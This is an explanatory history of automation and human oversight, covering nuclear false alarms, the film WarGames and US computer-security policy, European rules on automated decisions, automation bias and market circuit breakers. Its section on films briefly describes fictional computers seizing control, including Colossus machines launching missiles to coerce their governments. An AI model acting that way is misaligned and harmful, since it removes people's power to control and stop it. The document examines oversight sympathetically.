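The same reviewer imagined a commission of 1907 advising on the future of horses. Employment for horses had risen for as long as anyone could remember, so the commission would have forecast further growth and recommended tax cuts if it faltered. Then the car, the lorry and the tractor arrived, and no amount of government spending could have saved the horses' jobs. People differ from horses because they can learn new work and vote. But the reviewer argued that raising total demand no longer solves unemployment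 once machines can do most tasks better and more cheaply. The main issue then is how a country divides its income between workers and the owners of the machines.

### The hearings as a model for AI policy

In *Lessons From 1955*, Kevin Frazier (2025), a legal scholar at the University of Texas, argues that the report of Patman's subcommittee offers today's lawmakers a framework for governing AI. He praises the report for considering growth, education, local needs and the duties of employers together, and for treating regulation as something to adjust as evidence comes in. By contrast, he thinks current policy focuses too much on hypothetical long-term risks and too little on workers who may soon lose their jobs. He would add measures such as training accounts that people keep when they change jobs, and reports from companies that use AI on a large scale.

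His case is strongest on statistics. The 1960s debate depended on figures for output, hours and unemployment, and nobody could have tested the memorandum's claims without them.

The 1955 report is a weak precedent for a programme of action because the subcommittee proposed no major economic law. It said companies should bear the human costs of automation but did not legally require them to. Within six years unemployment was above 7 per cent, and Congress had to start a retraining programme. Frazier credits the growth of the 1950s and 1960s with easing the change, but the fall in unemployment after 1964 owed more to tax cuts and war spending than to the hearings. The subcommittee was also studying machines that did what their owners wanted. Its advice on jobs and schools has little bearing on an AI system that people cannot stop in time, and is no reason to neglect that danger.

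The American experience shows that unemployment can rise as impressive new machines arrive without the machines being the main cause, but it can't show that people will always find other work. In the 1960s, employers who wanted to produce more still had to hire people, including many with little education, so Theobald and Boggs were wrong to expect machines to take the new jobs. If AI systems did take most new jobs, a tax cut like the one in 1964 could raise output without reducing unemployment.

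## Nuclear warning computers, false alarms and the film "WarGames", from 1960

Officers who relied on computers to watch for Soviet missiles had only minutes to discover a mistake, whereas companies that automated their factories in the 1950s and 1960s had months or years. Wiener had worried most about this danger in his article of May 1960. That autumn the United States switched on a radar station in Greenland that raised a false alarm within days.

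### Minutes to decide

A missile fired from the Soviet Union would take roughly half an hour to reach North America. The US Air Force proposed a chain of radars to detect such missiles in 1955, but shelved the plan because it would cost about $1.3 billion. It revived the idea within weeks of the Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957. *History of BMEWS, 1957-1964*, an official Air Force study by Ray, describes the resulting Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, which had stations in Greenland, Alaska and England. The largest radars sent out two fans of radio pulses, one above the other. When an object crossed them, a computer estimated its path and where it would land, and passed the result to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command in Colorado.

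The system gave at least 15 minutes' warning, which mattered most for the bombers, since they could survive an attack only by taking off before it arrived. Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues (1975) note in *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* that a commander could send up bombers on a doubtful warning and call them back, an advantage over missiles, which could not be recalled.

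Missiles on submarines near the coast later cut the time further. Robert Gates, a White House aide in the 1970s who later ran the CIA, estimated that the president had three to seven minutes to order retaliation. By 1979 the American war plan included an option to launch land-based missiles before Soviet warheads could destroy them. William Odom, a military aide at the White House, objected that warning systems were "just not good enough" to show that the missiles were under attack, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents.

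Odom soon received a false alarm himself, when the Pentagon telephoned at four in the morning on 3 October 1979 to say that a radar had detected a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. The radar had actually picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit. In the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), he recalls wondering how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

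No president could check a radar in that time, so the engineers who designed the displays and the officers who wrote the response procedures settled part of the decision in advance. Soviet leaders also had a stake in this work, since an American mistake could kill them.

### The moon over Greenland

False alarms were routine on earlier radars. In a four-month test of the Arctic radar line that watched for bombers, held in 1958, one type of radar set off about 9,750 alarms, and operators judged only 14 per cent of them genuine. Another type sometimes gave four false alarms a minute, and Wainstein and colleagues report that its operators lost confidence in it.

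On 5 October 1960 the new radar station at Thule, in Greenland, detected something crossing its lower radar fan and, 20 minutes later, its upper one. NORAD's display went to alarm level five, the highest at the time. The object was the rising moon. The computer had predicted no impacts, so NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false. Engineers then blocked the moon's echoes from reaching the computer. Later they had to deal with false reports caused by satellites and by vehicles near the antennas.

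In *The Moon and Nuclear War*, a popular and more frightening account, Wright (2015) writes that the signals indicated a massive Soviet attack with 99.9 per cent certainty. Ray gives the alarm level but no percentage, and the missing impact predictions he describes explain why the staff stayed calm.

### A test on the live screens

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens showed a mass attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. The same attack appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled US bombers and land-based missiles. A simulated attack meant for a computer test had entered the live warning system.

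*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979) set out the official explanation for President Carter. Zbigniew Brzezinski was his national security adviser, and Harold Brown, the defence secretary, wrote the main account. According to Brown, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed inconsistencies within a minute. Some of their data came directly from the satellites and radars, which showed no attack. An emergency conference dismissed the warning in less than six minutes.

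By then, ten fighters had taken off, as had the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* (Kimball, 2019) states that bomber and missile forces went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear force. Brown wanted to reassure Carter, but he could hardly have hidden a full alert from him.

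The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, read about the incident and wrote privately to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that American officials replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, thought the reply was insulting. He told colleagues that such alarms were not rare and that complacency about them disturbed him.

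Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, but NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce exactly what had gone wrong. The Air Force spent $16 million on a separate test centre. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, concluded that the centre should prevent a repeat because engineers no longer ran tests on the live computers. The remedy worked even without a full explanation of the fault, because it kept test data off the warning screens.

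### The chip that typed twos

The false alarms of June 1980 came from messages meant to show that the communication lines were working. NORAD sent these constantly to the other command posts, in the same format as a real attack warning but with zeros for the number of missiles. A 46-cent chip began randomly replacing some zeros with twos, so 000 could become 002 or 200. NORAD's own warning screen stayed blank because it got its data by another route, and NORAD had no display of what it was sending out.

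The first sign came on 28 May, when Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and a reserve command post's showed 9,000, but nobody reacted. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, Strategic Air Command's screen showed two missiles from submarines, and seconds later 200. NORAD told the command by telephone that it had no sign of any launch, but within two minutes bomber crews were running to their aircraft and starting the engines. The command's screen cleared, then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Next the Pentagon's screen showed 200 missiles, followed by 220 that had supposedly already landed.

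Hart and Goldwater (1980) investigated for the Senate and found, in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, that every command post had recognised the data as false within minutes. The sensors showed no missiles, the numbers followed no plausible pattern of attack, and the posts were seeing different numbers. Yet the Pentagon's duty officer escalated the discussion to a threat assessment conference, one level below the conference that would bring in the president. The senators wrote that this was meant to end the incident and inform everyone. The escalation also caused an airborne command post in the Pacific to take off, and the conference ended 32 minutes after the first false reading.

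When engineers ran the same equipment again on 6 June to find the fault, it recurred. A software check installed after the first alarm failed to catch it. Bomber crews started their engines again, although the staff now knew that the system produced false numbers.

In the Department of Defense memorandum *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown told Carter that his confidence in the computers had fallen further. He also warned that officers used to false alarms might ignore a real one. He wanted complete honesty inside the government, but he wanted the repairs made "with a minimum of publicity".

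Brzezinski's famous telephone call probably came that June night. In Gates's memoir, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report about 250 missiles, then raised the number to 2,200. He called again to cancel the warning a minute before Brzezinski planned to call the president. The National Security Archive linked the story to November 1979. The hour and the numbers fit June better, but Gates blames an exercise tape, which fits November, so he or Brzezinski may have merged the two alarms.

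Officials disagreed about how dangerous these events had been. Hart and Goldwater denied that the country had come close to nuclear war and credited the people who judged the data. GAO testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The senators were right that nobody took an irreversible step, but officers had let their procedures continue even though they had judged the data correctly. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a minute-by-minute reconstruction, finds no good reason for the threat assessment conference and suggests that the checklists lacked an option for distrusting the display.

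NORAD changed the test message so it no longer resembled a warning, and gave its staff a screen showing what they were sending. In most circumstances, Strategic Air Command's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before alerting crews. The control loop had failed because people could not see enough of this information, and the changes let them see more of it.

### Colonel Petrov's five missiles

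Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite signalled a missile launch from the United States, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who commanded the centre south of Moscow that checked such signals, told his superiors that the alarm was false.

Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, offer a probable cause. The satellite viewed the American missile fields from a low angle so that the atmosphere would absorb stray light. That night the sun, the satellite and a missile base in Montana were in line, and high clouds may have reflected sunlight into the sensors. The following year the Soviet Union apparently added a satellite that watched from a different angle.

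Petrov had less information than the Americans in 1980, who could compare NORAD's numbers with other sensors. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. This was sensible, but it would not have helped him if the satellite had reported 200.

Petrov's judgement was brave and correct, but it may not have prevented a nuclear war, as people often say it did. Several higher command posts would also have assessed the alarm, and Soviet plans at the time relied mainly on retaliating after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Confirming the alarm would have made a tense year more dangerous, but it would not necessarily have led to a launch.

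### What the earlier films imagined

Two films from 1964 had already shown nuclear war starting by mistake. In *Fail-Safe*, a faulty component sends American bombers an order to attack Moscow. The crews have orders to ignore voice messages past a certain point, so they disregard the president when he tries to call them back. In *Dr. Strangelove*, a deranged general orders the attack. Officials find the recall code, but one damaged bomber cannot receive it. Its bomb sets off a Soviet "doomsday machine" that nobody can switch off. The machine could not deter anyone because its builders had kept it secret.

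*Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) is the only one of the three films in which the machine rebels. The American government gives a computer sole control of its missiles and seals it in a mountain so that nobody can interfere. This policy works as planned, but it leads to the failure. When the governments cut the computer's link to its Soviet counterpart, the two machines launch missiles to force the governments to restore it.

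In all of these films, people know that something has gone wrong but cannot stop it. In the real alarms, people could still stop the response but did not know at first whether the attack was real. A viewer of the films might ask for better recall codes or for no computer at all, but the officers of 1980 needed a test message that did not look like a warning of attack.

The National Security Archive compares Kubrick's doomsday machine with Perimeter, a Soviet system of the 1980s. If leaders were out of contact and nuclear weapons had exploded, Perimeter would let a few officers in a bunker launch rockets that transmitted firing orders to the missiles. Like Kubrick's machine, Perimeter was kept secret, but it was less automatic because it relied on those officers. The comparison shows only a resemblance, since the Soviet government had a practical motive. It feared that a first strike would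 kill everyone able to order retaliation.

### President Reagan asks a question

*WarGames*, released on 3 June 1983, combined a false alarm with a computer that could launch missiles. After some officers fail to turn their launch keys in a drill, officials give the task to a computer. A teenager, David Lightman, connects to it by telephone, thinking he has found a games company, and starts a simulated war. NORAD's screens show it as a real attack. The staff eventually discover the mistake, but the computer keeps trying to win and searches for the launch code. It follows its instructions literally and stops only after simulating enough wars to learn that nobody wins.

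The film's writers, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, consulted Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force. In MEL Magazine's *Oral History of How the Movie 'WarGames' Inspired Ronald Reagan's Cybersecurity Policies*, Lasker recalls Ware telling them that NORAD's computers were not as isolated as officials claimed, because staff left connections open to work from home.

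Lasker's parents were friends of the Reagans, and he arranged for the president to see the film at Camp David on 4 June. Mark Weinberg, a press aide who was there, remembers Nancy Reagan breaking the silence afterwards to ask whether it could really happen.

According to *Dark Territory*, a book by the journalist Fred Kaplan, Reagan described the plot to a White House meeting on 8 June and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" Vessey's staff passed the question to Donald Latham, a defence official who had worked at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. A week later Vessey reported that the problem was "much worse than you think". In Kaplan's account, the question led through memos, studies and working groups to a presidential directive, NSDD-145, which Reagan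 signed on 17 September 1984. It warned that foreign intelligence agencies were already breaking into government computers and telecommunications, and it put the NSA in charge of securing them.

This is better evidence than a resemblance or a citation. An eyewitness confirms the screening and Reagan's later mention of the film, and Kaplan describes a chain of decisions leading to a signed document. The evidence therefore counts as testimony and partly traces the film's effect. However, New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018) and Zappone's *NSDD-145* both rely on Kaplan for the exchange with Vessey, so they do not independently confirm it. A full trace would also have to show what Latham's office planned to do before June 1983.

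Some of that work was already under way. Ware had warned publicly about break-ins to shared computers in 1967, President Carter had issued a directive on protecting telecommunications in 1977, and the Defense Department had set up a computer security centre at the NSA in 1981. Vessey could answer within a week because specialists already knew about the weakness. The film prompted the president's question, which gave them a reason to act sooner and at a higher level. Latham chose the NSA because of his own experience of the agency, not because of the film.

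Weinberg denies that films changed Reagan's policies on nuclear weapons or the Soviet Union. His denial is compatible with Kaplan's account, which concerns computer security. David Scott Lewis, a hacker who advised the writers, goes much further, claiming in MEL Magazine that the film led both superpowers to disconnect weapons from networks and put more people in the loop. He offers no evidence, and NORAD had made its main repairs three years before the film, after the false alarms.

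The directive also dealt with only part of the danger in the film: it addressed Lightman's telephone connection but not the missile-launching computer that most viewers remember. That was a reasonable choice, because intruders really could get into American computers, while no American computer had the power to launch missiles.

Congress objected to the directive's remedy. Jack Brooks, the Texas congressman who had requested the GAO report on NORAD, did not want an intelligence agency supervising civilian computers. The Computer Security Act of 1987 made the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency, responsible for setting standards for unclassified federal systems. Kaplan writes that the original directive would have brought every computer in America under the NSA's gaze. That seems exaggerated, since a presidential directive binds government agencies, not private owners.

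Members of Congress also watched clips of the film at hearings on computer crime, and in 1984 they passed the first federal law against hacking, which they expanded in 1986. But a group of Milwaukee teenagers had broken into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, and one of the teenagers testified in September 1983. The use of clips at the hearings therefore doesn't establish whether the film or the real break-ins persuaded legislators.

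### Promises to keep people in charge

Governments later stated the principle that *WarGames* had dramatised. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of, and involved in, all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. The American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, later said that AI "should not be in the loop" for such decisions. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, meeting in Lima, affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the first such joint statement by American and Chinese leaders, but it was not a treaty and provided no means of checking compliance.

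The following month Congress made it American policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, over the objections of several nuclear-armed states.

The 2022 promise goes further than the Lima statement because it also covers the information leaders receive. That difference matters because in June 1980 people controlled the decision to use nuclear weapons throughout, yet a faulty chip still led bomber crews to start their engines. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* imagines the same night with an AI-generated assessment in place of the numbers. A call to NORAD might not reveal whether the assessment was right if NORAD's staff did not know how the software had reached it. To catch the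 error, officers would still need sensor data that had not passed through that software, and enough time to examine it.

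## Databanks, cockpits and stock markets: rules for human oversight, from 1965

NORAD's officers could look at their own screens, but the ordinary people whose records governments were moving onto computers during the same years could see neither the records nor what officials did with them. The resulting alarm led to privacy laws on both sides of the Atlantic. In Europe it also led to a rule that a computer should not make important decisions about a person by itself. That rule depends on human oversight, in which a person watches an automated system and can correct, overrule or stop it. People are often bad at this job, mostly for reasons other than laziness.

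### The data center that nobody built

The American proposal came from economists who wanted better statistics. Kraus (2013), in *Statistical Dèjá Vu*, recounts that a committee under Richard Ruggles of Yale reported on federal data in April 1965. Twenty agencies held more than 600 major data sets, on some 100 million punched cards and 30,000 computer tapes, and researchers often could not find out what existed. The committee proposed a National Data Center to preserve the data and open them to scholars. Edgar Dunn, a consultant to the Bureau of the Budget, added that the center should match records from different agencies, because linked records would reveal the most about how society worked.

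Linking records also frightened people, because anyone who could match a tax return to a school record could start a file on the person they belonged to. Cornelius Gallagher, a New Jersey Democrat, held hearings in the House of Representatives in July 1966. He accepted that nobody meant to compile dossiers, but he worried about what an innocent statistical center "could turn into as the years roll by". Time magazine wrote that Gallagher and others saw the center as a "computerized fact vampire". The New York Times wrote of an "Orwellian nightmare", and other papers put Big Brother in their headlines. The writer Vance Packard told the hearing that if Big Brother came to the United States, he might be "a relentless bureaucrat obsessed with efficiency".

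The proposal's supporters were barely prepared for this. Dunn later called his scant discussion of privacy "a gigantic oversight" and explained that he had been writing for statisticians, who took confidentiality for granted. According to *Americans on File*, a newspaper article from May 1968, Gallagher's hearings had stalled the plan even though five government reports in two years had favoured it. That August his subcommittee recommended postponing the center, and the government never built it.

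The newspapers cited Orwell openly, but it is hard to say what this added beyond a short name, "Big Brother", for a worry that would otherwise have taken a paragraph to explain. Gallagher's own list of dangers included errors in the data, misuse by staff and misuse by people connecting from elsewhere, all of which were plausible without the novel. The novel also didn't closely match the worry, since Orwell's police watch people through screens on their walls rather than through records such as tax returns.

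Federal agencies still held their records after the center was stopped. A Senate survey found that they had more than three billion records on individuals, and Look magazine pointed out in 1968 that agencies able to match one another's files effectively had a data center. Congress regulated the files in the Privacy Act of 1974, which forbids federal agencies to keep secret systems of records, lets people see and correct what agencies hold on them, and restricts sharing. Kraus treats the Act as the culmination of the alarm of the 1960s, but the Watergate scandal, which forced President Nixon to resign in August 1974, probably did as much to get it passed. A government advisory committee had set out the Act's main principles in 1973.

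The Act covers federal agencies, not private companies, and it originally allowed those agencies to let a computer make decisions. Congress added one limit in 1988. When an agency compares two databases and finds a suspicious match, it generally has to verify the information independently before it stops someone's benefits.

### A hunt for the French

France's statistical institute planned to give every person a single identifying number for use across all public files. It called the project SAFARI. Vitalis notes in *Informatique et liberté* that neither the project's secrecy nor its name calmed fears. In March 1974 Philippe Boucher wrote about it in Le Monde under a headline that translates as "SAFARI, or the hunt for the French".

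According to the official inquiry that followed (Commission informatique et libertés, 1975), the plans provoked strong reactions in the press and the public, and the prime minister then forbade ministries to link any more files without his permission and asked for proposals for a law. This is stronger evidence than a citation, because a government document records both the alarm and the order that followed it. Work on the problem had begun before the article, however. The Conseil d'État, the government's legal adviser, had made suggestions in 1971, and the justice ministry had studied the question in 1972. As with *WarGames* and computer security, publicity gave priority to a problem that specialists already knew about.

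The commission looked for people whom computers had harmed and found few. Private agencies were offering to tell employers which workers to distrust, for example, but they still kept their files by hand. The commission recommended acting anyway, because most safeguards would take years to have an effect.

The commission's most original worry was about the computer's reputation for never making mistakes. A program can detect a contradiction in the data, but it cannot be surprised by false data or unfair reasoning. Its results would still carry authority, and whoever had used the computer would usually have an interest in invoking that authority. The commission accepted that computers could inform and prepare a decision, provided that a person really exercised judgement before making it, but it considered relying on them entirely to judge human situations an abdication.

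The commission also saw why this advice might fail. An official who consults a computer model of a city's transport usually cannot examine how the model works, and has only common sense with which to question an impressive quantity of figures. In practice, the specialists who built the model start to make the decision. The commission therefore wanted them to disclose their data and every step of their reasoning.

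Parliament adopted the law in December 1977, and it took effect as the law of 6 January 1978. Under the final text, in the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), no court decision that assesses someone's behaviour may be based on an automated profile of that person, while public authorities and private companies may not use such a profile as the *sole* basis for such a decision. The text also gives people the right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them. An independent commission of 17 members, the CNIL, would supervise these rules.

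The word "sole" has caused problems ever since. A bank breaks the rule if it lets a computer refuse a loan by itself, but it may comply if a clerk glances at the refusal and signs it.

### The word "solely" in European law

The European Union's Data Protection Directive of 1995 spread a version of the French rule to every member state. Its Article 15 gave people a right not to be subject to decisions that significantly affect them and are based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate things such as their creditworthiness or performance at work. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, carried the right into its Article 22. That article allows fully automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. When the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand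 human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Data protection authorities say that human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

A German case tested whether a company could avoid the rules on automated decisions by leaving the final decision to another company. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had reached the score, it outlined its method, kept the weights secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The lender could not have explained the score either, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The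 German court had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases, so the lender's employees had little influence on the outcome.

In February 2025 the same court ruled on the case of an Austrian whom a phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract. It held that the credit agency had to explain intelligibly how it had used the person's data, and that handing over a formula would not be enough. The right to such an explanation is close to the French right of 1978 to contest the reasoning.

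The EU's AI Act of 2024 instead places duties on the people who make and use AI systems. Article 14 requires makers to design "high-risk" systems, such as those used to select job applicants or assess creditworthiness, so that people can effectively oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves oddly, disregard or reverse its output, and bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. The Act includes a specific warning about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other features, two competent people generally have to confirm the match before anyone acts on it.

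Article 14 was due to apply to the first high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but a law postponing it entered into force six days earlier, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. Lawmakers explain in the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) that technical standards and national arrangements for checking compliance were late. This is a reasonable excuse, because an engineer can do little with a duty to make a system stoppable until someone has settled how fast it must stop and what counts as safe. But the delay lets employers and lenders use high-risk systems without meeting Article 14 for more than a year longer.

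The GDPR rule is still in force in December 2026, but the EU may yet change it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even when a person could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early draft from the member states appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The governments agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but they still have to negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Britain, which kept the GDPR when it left the EU, loosened its own version in 2025 and now allows most fully automated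 decisions as long as people can ask for a human review.

### Weizenbaum's refusal

European law allows computers to be used in almost any decision if a person is also involved. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wanted computers excluded from some decisions altogether.

In the mid-1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that could imitate a psychotherapist by picking out key words and turning a patient's statements into questions. He was dismayed by how people took to it. His secretary, who had watched him write the program, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues suggested that a computer might one day treat several hundred patients an hour.

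In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum argued that computers ought not to be given certain tasks, even if they could reach a judge's verdicts or a therapist's conclusions. He thought people learn what matters to others by living a human life, with a body, a family and the knowledge that they will die. A computer would judge people from a starting point foreign to them. He also described large programs that many people had patched over the years until nobody understood them. If such a program makes a decision, no one can give its reasons or answer for them. He concluded that people should not give computers tasks that demand wisdom until someone knew how to make computers wise.

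John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, reviewed the book harshly. He found it moralistic and unclear about what should be forbidden. On therapy, he replied that using a computer would be moral if it cured people. That is a good answer for medicine, where we can check whether patients improve. It works less well for sentencing, because people disagree about what a good sentence achieves, and the prisoner is owed reasons from someone who can be held to them.

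McCarthy's complaint about vagueness is stronger. Many official decisions require no wisdom, such as working out a pension from a person's age and contributions, and the French commission had exempted such decisions. Human judgement is also not always more humane. A borrower with a foreign surname might prefer a program with published rules to a prejudiced bank manager. Weizenbaum's argument is most persuasive when the decision depends on someone's character. The French legislators of 1978 partly agreed with him about such decisions, in that their rule for courts left out the word "sole".

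### Bainbridge's ironies

Leaving a person in charge helps only if that person can do the job. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who studied how people run industrial plants, explained in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) why automation itself makes the job difficult.

Her argument starts with a designer who considers human operators unreliable and wants to remove them. The designer automates whatever can be specified and leaves the operator the rest, which is mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

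Taking over requires skill, and skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years only watching may have lost them. Yet operators have to step in when something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than running the plant on an ordinary day. They also need time to understand what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators would come into the control room a quarter or half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator summoned by an alarm must act without that preparation.

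Watching is no easier, because research on radar operators had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective attention for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice if an alarm fails. If the computer makes decisions faster and with more information than the operator, the operator cannot check them as they are made, which is Wiener's point about speed. A good automatic controller may also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

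Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the most spending on training. She also observed that the supervisors of the 1980s had learned their skills by running plants by hand, a chance their successors would not have. Her remedies included regular spells of manual control, practice on simulators and equipment that fails obviously.

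The loss of Air France flight 447 closely matches her account. On 1 June 2009 the Airbus was crossing the Atlantic at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot switched itself off. One of the two co-pilots pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, which meant its wings no longer provided enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it. The speed readings recovered within about a minute. The pilots never worked out that the aircraft had stalled, and it hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. All 228 people aboard died.

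French investigators found that the co-pilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude. The design was also partly to blame, because the stall warning stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computers treated it as invalid, and it came back when the pilot briefly and correctly lowered the nose. Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in similar conditions and landed safely, so the handover did not make a crash inevitable. Fatal airline accidents also became many times rarer over the decades in which cockpits grew more automated. Bainbridge's ironies are a reason to train pilots differently rather than to remove the autopilot.

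A 2014 experiment refines her point about skills. Stephen Casner and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator and took away the automation piece by piece. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly sound. They had much more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed. A refresher course in handling the controls would therefore not address the more serious weakness.

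A supervisor can also end up taking the blame. When an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, Rafaela Vasquez was at the wheel to watch the road and brake if the system failed. Federal investigators found that she had spent about a third of the trip looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber for doing too little about the inattention that such work predictably causes. The company had recently cut its crews from two people to one. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but prosecutors did not charge Uber. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

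### Supervisors put to the test

Even in slower tasks than saving an aircraft, such as reading a scan with an AI system's suggestion on the screen, people make the mistakes Bainbridge described. In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to classify, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82 to 46 per cent, so expertise helped but fell well short of protecting them. No patient's treatment depended on the answers, and doctors in a clinic might be more careful or more tired.

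Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found evidence of fading skill at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. They compared examinations done without the system, 795 before its introduction and 648 after. The share in which doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so differences between the two periods may explain part of the fall. If the effect is real, it appeared within months, much faster than the change of generations Bainbridge had in mind.

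A broader review by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) found more mixed results. It combined 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. It tended to do better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people. This is awkward for rules such as Article 14, because employers and hospitals will mostly adopt systems that outperform their staff. But oversight has purposes besides average accuracy, and a supervisor who introduces a few small errors may still be worth having if she prevents one disaster.

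People do sometimes catch a machine's mistakes. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who take calls about possible child neglect see a computer-generated risk score before they decide whether to open an investigation. For a time, a software fault made the system display some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that the staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, even though overriding the highest scores required a supervisor's approval. Like the officers at NORAD in 1980, the staff had information that had not passed through the faulty system, because they had heard the caller and could look up the family's records. The radiologists had the scan, but they had to interpret it with the suggestion already in front of them.

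The legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and concluded in 2022 that people mostly cannot do what these policies require of them. He argued that the promise of oversight also makes it easier to adopt a flawed system and then blame the person using it. He proposed that agencies should have to show that the planned oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. Such a test would suit Article 14. A company could plant known errors among a system's outputs and count how many its overseers catch, which would reveal far more about the quality of oversight than a training certificate does.

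### Stopping the market

Stock exchanges have a safeguard that does not depend on anyone staying alert. When prices fall by a set amount, trading stops automatically.

On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index of leading American shares fell 22.6 per cent. Many large investors were using "portfolio insurance", a strategy of selling as prices fell, guided by computer models. Each round of selling pushed prices lower, which triggered more selling. Economists still dispute how much of the crash this caused. A presidential task force recommended trading halts, known as circuit breakers, to give people time to find out what was happening and bring in buyers. Exchanges adopted them, and the rules have changed several times since.

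| From | Fall in a day that triggers a halt | Length of halt |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 or 400 points on the Dow | 1 or 2 hours |
| 1997 | 350 or 550 points on the Dow | 30 minutes or 1 hour |
| 1998 | 10, 20 or 30 per cent on the Dow | Up to 2 hours, or the rest of the day |
| 2013 | 7, 13 or 20 per cent on the broader S&P 500 index | 15 minutes for the first two, the rest of the day for the third |

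The first halt, on 27 October 1997, showed that a threshold set in points goes out of date as share prices rise. When the exchanges chose 250 points, a fall of that size was about 12 per cent of the Dow. By 1997 the threshold was 350 points, but share prices had risen so far that this was less than 5 per cent. Trading stopped for half an hour, and when it resumed, prices dropped quickly to the second threshold and the market closed early. Regulators then switched to percentages.

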